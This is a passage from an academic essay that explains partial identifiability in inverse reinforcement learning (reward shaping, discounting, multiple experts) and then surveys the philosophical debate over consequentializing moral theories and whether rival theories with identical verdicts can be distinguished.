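Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend. From home he can go straight to the meeting, or he can first deliver medicine to a hospital and arrive late. The three states are home, the hospital and the meeting, which is the final state. Going straight to the meeting gives a reward of 5. Going to the hospital gives 2, and going from there to the meeting gives 4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the hospital route has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so it is the better choice.

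*Potential shaping* turns this reward function into others with the same optimal policy. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states where the story ends, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If Φ is 10 for the hospital and 0 for home and the meeting, the step to the hospital now earns 2 + 9 = 11 and the step from there to the meeting earns 4 − 10 = −6. The route is still worth 11 − 0.9 × 6 = 5.6.

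Φ cancels because each state's number is added once and subtracted once. The step into the hospital adds 0.9 × 10, and the step out subtracts 10, discounted to 0.9 × 10 because it comes one step later. The same happens at every state along a longer route, leaving only −Φ(start). Shaping therefore changes the total for every route from the same starting point by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If Φ(home) were 3, both of the man's routes would lose 3.

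The man's choice of route fits both R and R′, though they give very different accounts of his values. According to R, he gains something by going on from the hospital to the meeting, while according to R′ that step is a burden he accepts to deliver the medicine.

Here is a third reward function, R″, which also favours the hospital route but isn't a shaped version of R:

| | R | R′ | R″ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
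| Home to meeting | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Home to hospital | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Hospital to meeting | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| Setting out for the hospital but ending up at the meeting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the hospital route | 5.6 | 5.6 | 20 |
| Value if the man reaches the hospital only half the time | 2.8 | 2.8 | 10 |

In the last row, roadworks have changed the transitions. Half the time when the man sets out for the hospital, he is diverted to the meeting and the medicine goes undelivered. Under R and R′, he should now go straight to the meeting, which is worth 5, but under R″ he should still try for the hospital. So R″ fits his original behaviour perfectly but leads to the wrong choice once the roads change.

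R′ could not have gone wrong in this way, because shaping does not change how policies rank. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given state s by the same amount, Φ(s). This holds under any transitions, because the potentials of later states cancel regardless of how likely each step is.

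It did depend on γ, though. If the man becomes less patient and γ falls to 0.7, the hospital route is worth 4.8 under R and 6.8 under R′, so the two reward functions recommend different routes. With Φ(hospital) = −60, even a fall in γ from 0.9 to 0.89 makes the shaped reward function and R recommend different routes. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor can cause this problem, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes next.

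### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) classify the ambiguity that each kind of data leaves about an agent's reward function. They suppose we have unlimited data of one kind, such as the agent's optimal actions in every state, and group together the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. The data can identify which group contains the true reward function, but can't narrow the choice any further.

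They apply the same idea to the uses of a reward function. If all the reward functions in a group lead to the same result in some application, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for that application. R and R′ are interchangeable for planning the man's route at γ = 0.9, but not for finding out whether he enjoys meeting his friend.

An agent that always acts optimally reveals the least about its rewards. We can assign any values to the states, then choose rewards that make each optimal action worth exactly its state's value and every other action worth less. The difference can be any positive amount, which is why R and R″ are in the same group.

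An agent whose mistakes follow a known pattern reveals more about its values than one that makes none. The usual assumption, called *Boltzmann rationality*, is that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value when the agent acts optimally afterwards, and β is higher for agents that err less. With β = 1, the man takes the hospital route 65% of the time under R and R′, where it is better by 0.6. Under R″, where it is better by 15, he almost never goes straight to the meeting.

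This works only if we know β. An agent with the reward function R″ and a β of 0.04 would also take the hospital route 65% of the time.

Researchers can also ask people to compare whole histories, such as the man's two routes from start to finish, or parts of histories. Assuming that people make mistakes in these comparisons at the Boltzmann rate, with a known β, the results are:

| Unlimited data on | What the data leave open | Separates R from R′? | Separates R from R″? |
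| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | no | no |
| A noisy agent's actions | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action | no | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, and the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach | no | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of histories | The rewards of impossible steps | yes | yes |

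Comparisons of parts are so informative because one can compare a single step with nothing. Under R, a person would prefer the step from the hospital to the meeting over nothing about 98% of the time, but under R′ she would do so less than 1% of the time.

People who never make mistakes reveal less in these comparisons than people who sometimes do, because the frequency of mistakes shows how strongly someone prefers one history to another. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage of noisy data depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes. Perfect comparisons show only the order of preference, which isn't enough for choosing between gambles. In the last section, the expected-number and bounded-value principles ranked all certain rescues in the same way and still disagreed about risky ones. Perfect comparisons between gambles over whole histories would help, because they determine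 the reward function except for shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, the rewards of unreachable steps, and multiplication by a positive number.

Recent papers use different terms for the limits on what a noisy agent reveals. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that shaping remains possible no matter how rich the data are, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a noisy agent's choices depend only on differences between the actions available in a state. A convention, such as setting the reward of one action to zero, can then pick out a single reward function from the group, but the agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer that function to the others.

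### Rewards hidden in an average

Moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action is more dangerous than reward shaping. An agent that chooses between risky actions responds to each action's average reward, so its choices don't show how much each outcome contributes to that average.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to land on the square directly to its right, the one diagonally up and to the right, or the one diagonally down and to the right. The other directions work the same way. One reward function could give 1 for each of the three outcomes of moving right. Another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the opposite rewards, the agent will behave identically under both functions. Once the grid is no longer slippery,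 only straight moves occur, and the agent goes left instead of right under the second function.

Skalse and Abate prove that any method with this ambiguity can fail in the same way after any change in the transitions, however small. The result is about the worst case, so a learning algorithm won't necessarily choose the misleading reward function. It also assumes that rewards depend on where an action leads. They add that an algorithm that favours simple reward functions may do better when the true one is simple, although Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that favouring simplicity is not enough when the algorithm must also learn how the agent errs.

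A verdict on a risky act can be ambiguous in the same way. If a person permits a dangerous operation, we may not learn how bad she thinks the patient's death would be.

### Observing several agents

Observing agents with the same values in different circumstances can narrow the set of reward functions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) works out when this succeeds, assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads.

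If rewards cannot depend on the destination, new transitions can reveal shaping. Suppose that setting out for the hospital earns 2 under R and 11 under R′, wherever the man ends up. After the roadworks, the attempt is worth 3.8 under R and 8.3 under R′, while going straight to the meeting is worth 5 under both. Going straight to the meeting is now better under R, and setting out for the hospital is better under R′, although the two reward functions agreed about the original roads. If rewards could also depend on the destination, as they did earlier, a shaped reward function would agree with R on any roads.

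Each agent's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state, so two agents in an environment with |S| states leave 2|S| unknowns. Because both agents have the same reward function, the rewards inferred from each must match for every state and action, which gives a set of linear equations. In general, we can recover the reward function up to an added constant if and only if 2|S| − 1 of these equations are independent. The constant can't be recovered because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change behaviour.

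The theorem also requires both agents to be noisy in a known way and to share the same states and actions. We must also know the transitions or have good enough estimates of them. Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all 100 had the 35 independent equations they needed. The condition also held in a grid with 100 states when the agents differed only in how often their moves failed to reach the intended state.

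Observing agents in the same environment who discount the future differently can also help. A noisy man with γ = 0.7 would take the hospital route 45% of the time under R and 86% of the time under R′, so observing both him and the original man would distinguish the two reward functions. But full recovery requires the actions to lead to different places in enough states, and in this example the man only has a choice at home. We could subtract 4 from the rewards of both actions there without affecting his behaviour at any discount factor.

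Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does, we can't recover the full reward function, even up to a constant, however many agents we observe. For example, a man who hates rain but can't affect the weather may never reveal through his choices how much he hates it.

We may not need to know exactly which values lie behind an agent's choices. In a grid with 400 states and a random wind, observing four agents under different wind patterns gave all the information that such agents could provide. The reward function was still ambiguous, but an agent trained on the inferred reward behaved optimally under a new wind pattern. In general, rewards inferred from two environments are guaranteed to give optimal behaviour in a third if and only if we would learn nothing more about the rewards by observing an agent there. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*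 (2026) similarly tries to preserve the strategic behaviour of interacting agents without recovering their rewards exactly.

Restricting the form of the rewards can also help. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, data from two agents supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could recover the weights exactly. As with the "and" rules earlier, the data identify a single answer only because someone has limited which answers to consider.

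### When people don't discount at a constant rate

All these results assume that the agent discounts by the same factor at each step. But people often seem to discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits afterwards and 0 for going home. With *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

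If she had foreseen her change of mind, she wouldn't have joined. If she always stuck to her original plan, she would have joined and exercised. One set of rewards can therefore produce three patterns of behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that even if we know which pattern she follows, we generally can't work out from her choices which policy would be optimal for her with a constant discount factor.

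Mistaken assumptions about how people choose are a problem for the whole field. Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a method that assumes optimal behaviour isn't robust to any departure from it. The Boltzmann model still ranks policies correctly if we are wrong about β, but not if we are wrong about anything else.

### How far this applies to moral verdicts

Verdicts have some advantages over behaviour. Nobody can move the man to a city with different roads just to learn about his values, but anyone can ask a person what he should do there. That person can also judge part of a history, or say whether a sunny day is better than a rainy one, so not all the limits on what choices reveal apply to verdicts. One person's verdicts on several imagined situations are also safer to combine than the behaviour of several people, who may not share the same values.

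The theorems themselves are harder to apply to moral judgments because they concern agents that try to maximize reward, whereas an act can be permissible without being the best available. Many people think that giving £1,000 to charity is better than giving £10, but that both are permitted. If "permitted" meant "has the highest value", the two gifts would be equally good. We could instead permit every act above some threshold, but then we would have to infer the threshold as well as the values from the verdicts.

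Whether an act is permissible may also depend on the other options. Suppose a man can rescue a drowning stranger only at serious risk to his own life. Many people would permit him either to make the rescue or to stay on the bank. Now suppose there are two strangers, and he could save both at the same risk. Many would still permit him to stay on the bank, but would forbid him to save one and leave the other. If the permitted acts are those with the highest value, then staying and saving one are equally good in the first case, but staying is better in the second, so no fixed values for these acts fit both verdicts.

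We could treat "saving one when he could have saved two" as a different act with its own value. That would fit the verdicts, but a person's judgments about one set of options would then be weaker evidence about any other set. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge a more general limit, that no reward function can represent certain tasks. They set those tasks aside by assuming that the agent is maximising some reward. Someone who extracts moral principles can't safely assume this, because moral theories disagree about whether morality has this form.

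Finally, moral principles are written in words, so there is no simple equivalent of adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a principle. A reader model has to turn the words into verdicts, and it does so inconsistently, so we don't have the exact rule connecting values to data that the theorems need.

We can still group rival principle sets without the theorems. For a given reader model and kind of question, two sets belong in the same group if they would produce the same answers to every such question. A and B are in the same group if we ask only about lies told for money, but in different groups if we also ask about the stranger. A and A\* are in the same group whatever acts we ask about, as long as the reader model applies both correctly.

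## Rival theories that agree on every case

We built A\* from A by adding one sentence, and the two agree about every act. Moral philosophers have a similar method for whole theories. *Act-consequentialism* permits an act if and only if no alternative open to the agent has a higher-ranked outcome. Utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by total welfare. To *consequentialize* a theory of another kind, we look for a ranking of outcomes that reproduces its verdicts.

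### The recipe

We start with the theory's verdicts on the acts available in each choice. We then describe the outcome of every act in full, including who did what and when. Finally, we rank the outcomes, placing those of permitted acts above those of forbidden alternatives.

The recipe needs a broad idea of an outcome. When a man breaks a promise, it becomes true of the world that he broke it, even though the breaking isn't an effect of his act. *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of Baumann's book, describes two ways to count such facts as consequences. Oldenquist argued in 1966 that we can treat nearly anything a person does as an effect of something smaller, so that lying is an effect of speaking in a certain way. Baumann objects that this changes the meaning of "consequence". Recent writers mostly follow James Dreier, who speaks of *constitutive* consequences. In his example, a badminton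 player values practice partly because it makes her fitter and partly because she counts the practice itself as part of a good life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies the recipe to the view that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which she breaks one. Both theories forbid lying, but according to the counterpart, lying is wrong because of how its outcome ranks, not because it violates God's will.

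### A ban on killing

Suppose a theory forbids killing an innocent person, even to prevent other killings. Ann can kill one innocent person, and if she doesn't, Bob and Carl will each kill someone. The theory forbids her to kill that person.

If a ranking of outcomes simply counts killings as bad, it will require one killing to prevent two, which the ban forbids. We could count a killing by Ann as worse than two by other people, but then Bob would have to kill someone whenever that would stop Ann from killing. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) shows why no single ranking can match the ban. Imagine one world in which only Ann kills and another in which only Bob does. Under the ban, Ann must choose the world in which Bob kills and Bob must choose the world in which Ann kills, so a single ranking would have to place each world above the other.

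The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking of worlds. Ann's ranks highest the worlds in which she doesn't kill, and Bob's ranks highest those in which he doesn't. Ann's ranking reflects what is good *relative to* her, which may differ from what is good *for* her. For example, letting two people die might ruin her life and still rank above killing.

Now suppose that if Ann kills someone today, the police will lock her up, and if she doesn't, she will kill two people tomorrow. A ranking that counts all her killings equally favours killing today. If the theory forbids today's killing too, the ranking has to depend on the time as well as the agent. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) describes the project as letting value vary with both.

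| What the ranking puts first | Kill one person to stop two killings by others | Kill one person today to avoid killing two tomorrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest killings by anyone | required | required |
| Fewest killings by the agent | forbidden | required |
| Fewest killings by the agent now | forbidden | forbidden |

Only the last ranking matches the ban in both cases. It also changes each day, since tomorrow Ann's ranking will give priority to not killing that day.

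According to the drowning verdicts from the last section, a man may save a lone stranger or stay on the bank, but he may not save just one of two strangers when he could save both. No single ranking of his options fits these verdicts, but two rankings used together can. Douglas Portmore's "Schefflerian utilitarianism" forbids an act only if some alternative is better both in the welfare of other people and in a total that counts the agent's own welfare ten times. Suppose each life saved is worth 1 and the risk to the man's own life lowers his welfare by 0.5.

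| Option | Welfare of others | Total, with his own welfare counted ten times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay on the bank | 0 | 0 |
| Save one | 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Save both | 2 | 2 − 5 = −3 |

Saving both strangers is better in both respects than saving one, so saving only one is forbidden. Staying is better than saving both in one respect and worse in the other, so the man may do either. If there is only one stranger, the man may save the stranger or stay, for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the factor of ten looks arbitrary.

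### Reasons to consequentialize

Portmore wants to keep what many people find attractive in utilitarianism without its unwelcome verdicts, such as permission to kill an innocent person for a slight gain in total pleasure. Even critics such as Philippa Foot have been drawn to the idea that it can't be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. Portmore holds that people who act intentionally are trying to make the world go a certain way, so their reasons for acting come from their reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. He adjusts his judgments about acts and about outcomes until they fit together, and he may give up some of the original theory's verdicts to do so.

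Dreier and Jennie Louise use the recipe to argue that the division between consequentialist and other theories isn't important. As Brown explains, Dreier wants to remove a stigma from common-sense morality. Its defenders seem to say that we must sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds paradoxical. If common-sense morality has a consequentialist counterpart, its defenders can say that Ann does what is best relative to her when she refuses to kill.

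Others have a practical motive. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own deontological theory so that he can apply decision theory to choices with uncertain results. He doesn't claim that the ranking explains why acts are wrong.

### Verdicts that no ranking can reproduce

Dreier and Portmore claim only that every *plausible* theory has a consequentialist counterpart. Brown argues that several familiar theories have none. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the permitted acts are those with the highest-ranked outcomes. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if its verdicts satisfy three conditions.

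One is *agent neutrality*, which requires that if two people face the same set of possible worlds, the same choices are permitted to both. The ban on killing violates this. Brown considers combining everyone's rankings into one ranking of worlds as seen from each person's position. But nobody chooses between a world from Ann's position and a world from Bob's, so the verdicts don't settle how these compare. Many combined rankings fit the verdicts, and Brown concludes that there is no single thing, the good, that everyone should maximise. Dreier could reply that he needs only one suitable ranking for each agent. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, rejects the starting point and argues that even agent-neutral value is consistent with bans like Ann's.

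The second condition is that at least one option is always permitted. A complete ranking of finitely many options always has something at the top. But suppose a theory says that breaking a promise is always wrong, and a woman has made two promises she can't both keep. Whatever she does is wrong, and no ranking of this kind can reproduce that verdict. Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas isn't plausible. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, which Brown's definition excludes. In such a ranking, X outranks Y, Y outranks Z and Z outranks X, so every option has something above it.

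We could also say that the two broken promises are incomparable, so that neither is at least as good as the other. Brown answers that an option is one of the best if nothing is better than it, and a consequentialist has to permit it. He gives the example of a guide who promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. If no sight is more impressive, the guide has kept his promise, even if nobody can say how the cathedral compares with Stonehenge.

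Brown calls the last condition *dominance*. If one option is permitted and another forbidden when both are available, the forbidden one must stay forbidden in every choice that includes the permitted one. Consider a theory that permits any act whose total welfare is at least 80% of the highest available:

| Total welfare of the options | Lowest permitted total | Permitted options |
| --- | --- | --- |
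| 120, 100 and 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80 and 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

In the first choice, 100 is permitted and 80 is forbidden, so any ranking has to place 100 above 80. In the second choice, both are permitted, so the same ranking has to place them equally. The drowning verdicts violate dominance too. Staying on the bank is permitted in both cases, but saving one is forbidden only when the man could have saved both. Schefflerian utilitarianism reproduces these verdicts, so Brown doesn't count it as consequentialist, although Portmore does.

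Brown welcomes these limits. If consequentialism could match any verdicts whatever, it would tell us only that right acts are right.

His conditions also help with extraction, because we can test whether a person's verdicts meet them before proposing any principles. If her verdicts repeatedly violate dominance, no scoring rule with fixed values for outcomes will fit them all. An extractor limited to such rules will therefore misrepresent some of her verdicts, however many it collects.

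### The reverse recipe

Philosophers can also *deontologize* a consequentialist theory by finding a non-consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. For example, a Kantian may hold that right acts are right because they show proper respect for humanity. If we also assume that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises pleasure, the result is a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as utilitarianism.

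Suppose a theory explains why acts are right by a feature G, and we would rather explain it by F. We can say that acts are right because they are F, and add that an act is F exactly when it is G. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, this works whenever F and G can coincide in this way. A\* came from A by this method, with the observer's approval as F and the balance of good over harm as G.

The added assumption can be hard to believe. Here is a deontologized version of A: "Lie or break a promise only if doing so respects everyone affected, where an act respects everyone exactly when it does more good than harm." This permits the lie to the stranger, as A does. But whether a lie respects the stranger ordinarily depends partly on what the stranger would accept. If an editor cut everything after the comma, a reader model would probably forbid the lie, and the two principles would no longer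 be equivalent.

### Gimmicks and explanations

In 1974 Robert Nozick considered a way to build rights into a consequentialist theory and dismissed such devices as gimmicky. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* tries to work out what is wrong with them by comparing them with a method from the philosophy of science. For any scientific theory, André Kukla constructs a rival according to which the theory holds while somebody is observing, but the universe follows other laws when nobody is. No observation can distinguish the two theories. Kukla admits that his rivals are bizarre.

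Baumann thinks consequentialized theories are more respectable. Amartya Sen and John Broome had already used the ideas behind the recipe, and some philosophers defend the resulting theories as true. He also considers two complaints that Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made about algorithms in science. One is that the constructed theory is superfluous because it predicts nothing new. A consequentialized theory gives no new verdicts either, but it offers a new explanation of the old ones.

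The other complaint, that the constructed theory depends on the original, is harder to answer. We have to consult the ban on killing to find out how Ann's ranking should go. Baumann replies that this is a fact about how we found the ranking, and that someone could have reached it independently by asking what Ann ought to prefer. The reply is fairly convincing for the first version of the ranking, since people seem to have a special responsibility for their own acts. It is less convincing for the version that depends on time, because it is hard to see why Ann should prefer killing two people tomorrow to killing one today unless we already think that killing today is wrong.

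Mark Schroeder (not S. Andrew Schroeder) doubts that "good relative to Ann" expresses an idea we have before we start theorising. We understand "good" and "good for Ann", but the relative notion seems to be a philosopher's invention. If so, the appeal of the claim that Ann may always do what is best doesn't carry over to the claim that she may always do what is best relative to her.

Portmore answers by ranking outcomes according to what the agent ought to prefer, a familiar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rescuer who can save only one of two groups of drowning people. A parent whose child is in the smaller group ought to prefer that the rescuer save that group, even if the rescuer ought to save the larger one. We can evidently judge what a person should prefer without first deciding what anybody should do, so we can use these judgments to check a proposed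 ranking. Brown instead defines "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised, much as chemists once defined phlogiston as whatever burning releases. That gives the phrase a clear meaning but loses the intuitive appeal that Portmore wanted to keep.

Paul Hurley objects that the ranking may explain nothing. If outcomes in which Ann kills rank low only because killing is wrong, their rank can't be what makes killing wrong. He calls such a ranking an "explanatory fifth wheel". W. D. Ross had similarly argued in 1939 that if breaking promises is bad, it is bad because it is wrong.

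In a related objection, Christopher Howard imagines that the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural explanation of why you mustn't kill the sixth person is that person's value. A consequentializer, he argues, has to appeal instead to a self-indulgent preference for keeping your own hands clean. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that the victim's value may explain what you ought to prefer, and that this explains why the killing is wrong. The reply shows that a consequentializer can consistently mention the victim, but not that the explanation has to go through preferences, since the victim's value could make the killing wrong directly.

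Benjamin Sachs adds that anyone can accept the ranking. A non-consequentialist can agree that Ann ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill, and still deny that this is why killing is wrong. None of these objections affects Lazar, who uses his ranking only to work out verdicts.

### One theory or two?

Dreier thinks that the ban and its counterpart are the same theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, because our ordinary idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to be separated from the idea of what we should choose. If he is right, there is nothing left to decide between two theories once they agree on every case.

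*Skeptical Repercussions*, another chapter of Baumann's book, compares this with an argument of Quine's. Suppose someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics. The new theory contains the sentence "Molecules are smaller than electrons", but it doesn't contradict the old one, because the two words have swapped meanings. Baumann replies that people understand "electron" only through physical theory, whereas they understand "good outcome" without any moral theory. When critics of consequentialism say that an act can be wrong even though it has the best outcome, they use the words in this ordinary sense and disagree with consequentialists about morality.

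An example from Frank Jackson also counts against Dreier. Wonderful things will happen if a man raises both arms, dreadful things if he raises only the left, and tolerable things otherwise. He is free to raise both, but he knows that if he raises the left he won't raise the right. Some philosophers say he shouldn't raise his left arm, because the result would be dreadful. Others say he should, because he should raise both. Both groups rank the outcomes the same way but disagree about what he ought to do, so "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" don't seem to express the same idea.

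Dietrich and List represent a moral theory's reasons (its *reasons structure*) separately from its verdicts (its *deontic content*), so two theories can agree on every verdict and still disagree about the reasons. As Baumann points out, we would have to treat such theories as one theory only if moral theories aimed only at correct verdicts, and most moral philosophers also want to know why acts are right.

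The difference shows up in what would change a believer's mind. Suppose one person thinks we should maximise pleasure because God wills it, and another thinks we should do so because producing the best outcome makes an act right. They agree about every act. But if both became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun, the first would have to accept that this was right, while the second wouldn't have to change any verdict.

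Some pairs of principles, however, are the same principle in different words. "Lie only if it does more good than harm" and "lie only if it does less harm than good" give the same reason as well as the same verdicts. One test is whether a defender of one principle would accept the other as a statement of her own reason.

### Parfit's convergence argument

Because the recipe can seem too easy, Baumann gives special weight to an example that doesn't use it. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival traditions agree about which acts are wrong. Each version tells us to follow certain principles:

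- **Kantianism:** the principles that everyone could rationally will.
- **Rule consequentialism:** the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
- **Contractualism:** the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Parfit argued that everyone could rationally will the principles that would make things go best, because everyone has reasons to want the impartially best outcomes and no other reasons decisively outweigh these. He also argued that these are the only principles everyone could rationally will, and that they are probably the ones nobody could reasonably reject. The consequentialist, Kantian and contractualist tests would then select the same principles, and so give the same verdicts. He concluded that defenders of the three theories have been "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

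The argument depends heavily on Parfit's view of reasons. A mother asked to accept principles that would cost her child's life may have a decisive reason to refuse, however good the principles are for everyone else. Baumann reports that representatives of all three traditions have also complained that Parfit misdescribes their view. The argument applies only to the versions he chose, which leave out act-consequentialism, for example. If those versions disagree about a case, he can't adjust the ranking of outcomes to make them agree, as a consequentializer can.

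Suppose it succeeds anyway. Parfit wanted to defend *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true, against the objection that even experts disagree about them. Agreement on verdicts would help answer that objection. But the three theories would still differ on why a wrong act is wrong. On one theory, it is wrong because nobody could will a principle that permits it; on another, because accepting such a principle would make things go worse; and on the third, because somebody could reasonably reject such a principle.

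### The sceptical argument

Baumann thinks that this leftover disagreement creates a new problem for realism. His argument adapts one from the philosophy of science:

1. Even our best moral theories have rivals that give the same verdicts.
2. Some of these rivals are equally believable.
3. When two rival theories are equally believable, we should believe neither.

It follows that we shouldn't believe even our best moral theories.

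The recipes support the first premise, though Brown's limits mean they may not work for every theory. The second premise is more doubtful, because simplicity or some other theoretical virtue might favour one rival. A sceptic about science has to show that such virtues fail to decide between rivals in biology, chemistry and many other fields. Moral theories usually claim to cover all of morality, so Baumann's sceptic needs only one rival as believable as the best theory. Baumann acknowledges that nobody can yet be certain which theory is best, which leaves the second premise unproven.

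People who reject the third premise may say that it is reasonable to keep a belief when equally well-informed people disagree. Baumann replies, borrowing from Crispin Wright, that in science we can often explain why another careful person doesn't know what we know, for instance because she lacked the right instrument. It is hard to find a similar explanation in ethics. A realist might say that the other person's false principles lead her to false verdicts, but here the two sides agree on every verdict and disagree only about what explains the verdicts. If one side claims to see directly which explanation is true, the other can claim the same.

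The argument counts only against the claim to know *why* acts are right or wrong. A person who can't choose between the ban on killing and its consequentialist counterpart can still believe that Ann mustn't kill, because both theories imply it. Baumann recognises that moral realists usually claim only that there are some moral truths, which could be truths about particular acts, so scepticism about theories doesn't refute them without further argument. The argument also doesn't affect realists who think there are moral truths but don't claim that we can know them.

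### When the reasons make a difference

If two theories give the same verdict in every case, a person who only wants to act correctly can use either one, as long as those verdicts stay fixed. In practice, people change their verdicts, and no written set of principles covers every case.

Suppose two people agree on every case, including that Ann may not kill someone even with the victim's consent. One thinks that killing violates the victim's rights, and the other thinks that Ann ought to prefer outcomes in which she doesn't kill. Both later decide that killing is permissible with consent. The first would naturally explain this by saying that people can waive their rights, which suggests that consent can make serious injury permissible too. The second can move outcomes in which Ann kills with consent up the ranking, which implies nothing about injury. The same change of mind can therefore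 lead them to different verdicts about other cases.

Extending a theory to risk causes a similar problem, including for Lazar's method. To turn the ban on killing into numbers, we can say that preventing *v* deaths is worth *v*/(1 + *v*), which never reaches 1, and that each killing by the agent now costs *W*. If *W* is 1 or more, no number of prevented deaths can make up for a certain killing, as the ban requires. But suppose an act is certain to prevent one death, which is worth 0.5, and has some chance of killing a bystander:

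| Cost of a killing (*W*) | Kill one person to prevent any number of deaths | Acceptable chance of killing the bystander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | forbidden | below 50% |
| 1,000 | forbidden | below 0.05% |
| infinite | forbidden | none |

All three versions give the same verdict whenever the results are certain, so those verdicts don't determine *W*. Someone who consequentializes a theory to apply it to risk has to get *W* from new verdicts about risky acts or from the reasons behind the ban. For example, if killing is wrong because it uses a person as a mere means, the ban may not cover an unintended risk to a bystander.

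Reasons also matter when we explain a verdict to someone. Bob's victim might ask Ann why she didn't save him. If she says, "I would have had to kill someone who has as much right to live as you," she gives him a reason he could weigh and perhaps accept. If she says, "The outcome in which I don't kill ranks higher relative to me," she gives the same verdict, but he would probably ask why her ranking should matter to him.

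## Choosing by simplicity and other theoretical virtues

The ban on killing and its consequentialist counterpart give the same verdicts, so anyone who prefers one of them needs another reason to do so. That reason is usually a *theoretical virtue*, a merit of a theory other than its fit with the verdicts, such as simplicity. We also need such a reason to choose among A, B and C as long as we have only the four original verdicts.

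### Five virtues that can conflict

| Virtue | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Simplicity of statement | A takes fewer words than A\*, the version with the perfectly informed observer. |
| Few basic considerations | A mentions only good and harm. "Lie only if a life is at stake or the person would accept it" mentions two separate things. |
| Scope | "Act only if it does more good than harm" covers theft as well as lies. |
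| Unity | A gives one reason for its verdicts on both lies and broken promises, instead of a separate rule for each. |
| Explanatory depth | C might explain why B works so often, since most people would accept a lie that saves a life. |

People often call several theoretical virtues "simplicity". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists different meanings of the word: fewer entities or causes, fewer adjustable parameters, fewer extra assumptions and more unified explanation.

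Shelly Kagan calls a moral theory simple if it derives many complicated judgments from a smaller number of basic principles. But as *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* points out, a theory with few principles may need a long manual for weighing them. Suppose a theory has five duties. A fixed order of priority takes only 6.9 bits to specify, because there are 120 possible orders. If the outcome of each conflict also depends on whether the stakes are high or low on each side, the manual needs 40 yes-or-no entries (40 bits), because there are ten pairs of duties and four combinations of stakes for each pair.

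A theory with few basic considerations can also be harder to state. One consequentialist might value only the total amount of good, but count extra good for much less when it goes to someone already well off. Another might value equality in itself. Baumann notes that the two could agree about how to distribute good in the actual world. The theory with only one basic value then needs a more complicated scale for measuring that value.

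Scope, unity and the rest are *formal* virtues, which would improve a theory on any subject. Moral theories may also have *substantive* virtues, which depend on what a moral theory is for. Act-consequentialists like that their theory always permits an agent to bring about the best outcome. Defenders of the ban on killing like being able to say that a killing by Ann is no worse as an event than a killing by Bob. Baumann knows of no convincing way to compare these virtues. He also doesn't expect simplicity to decide between Parfit's three theories, since their explanations of the principles they share are about equally simple.

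### Errors in the verdicts

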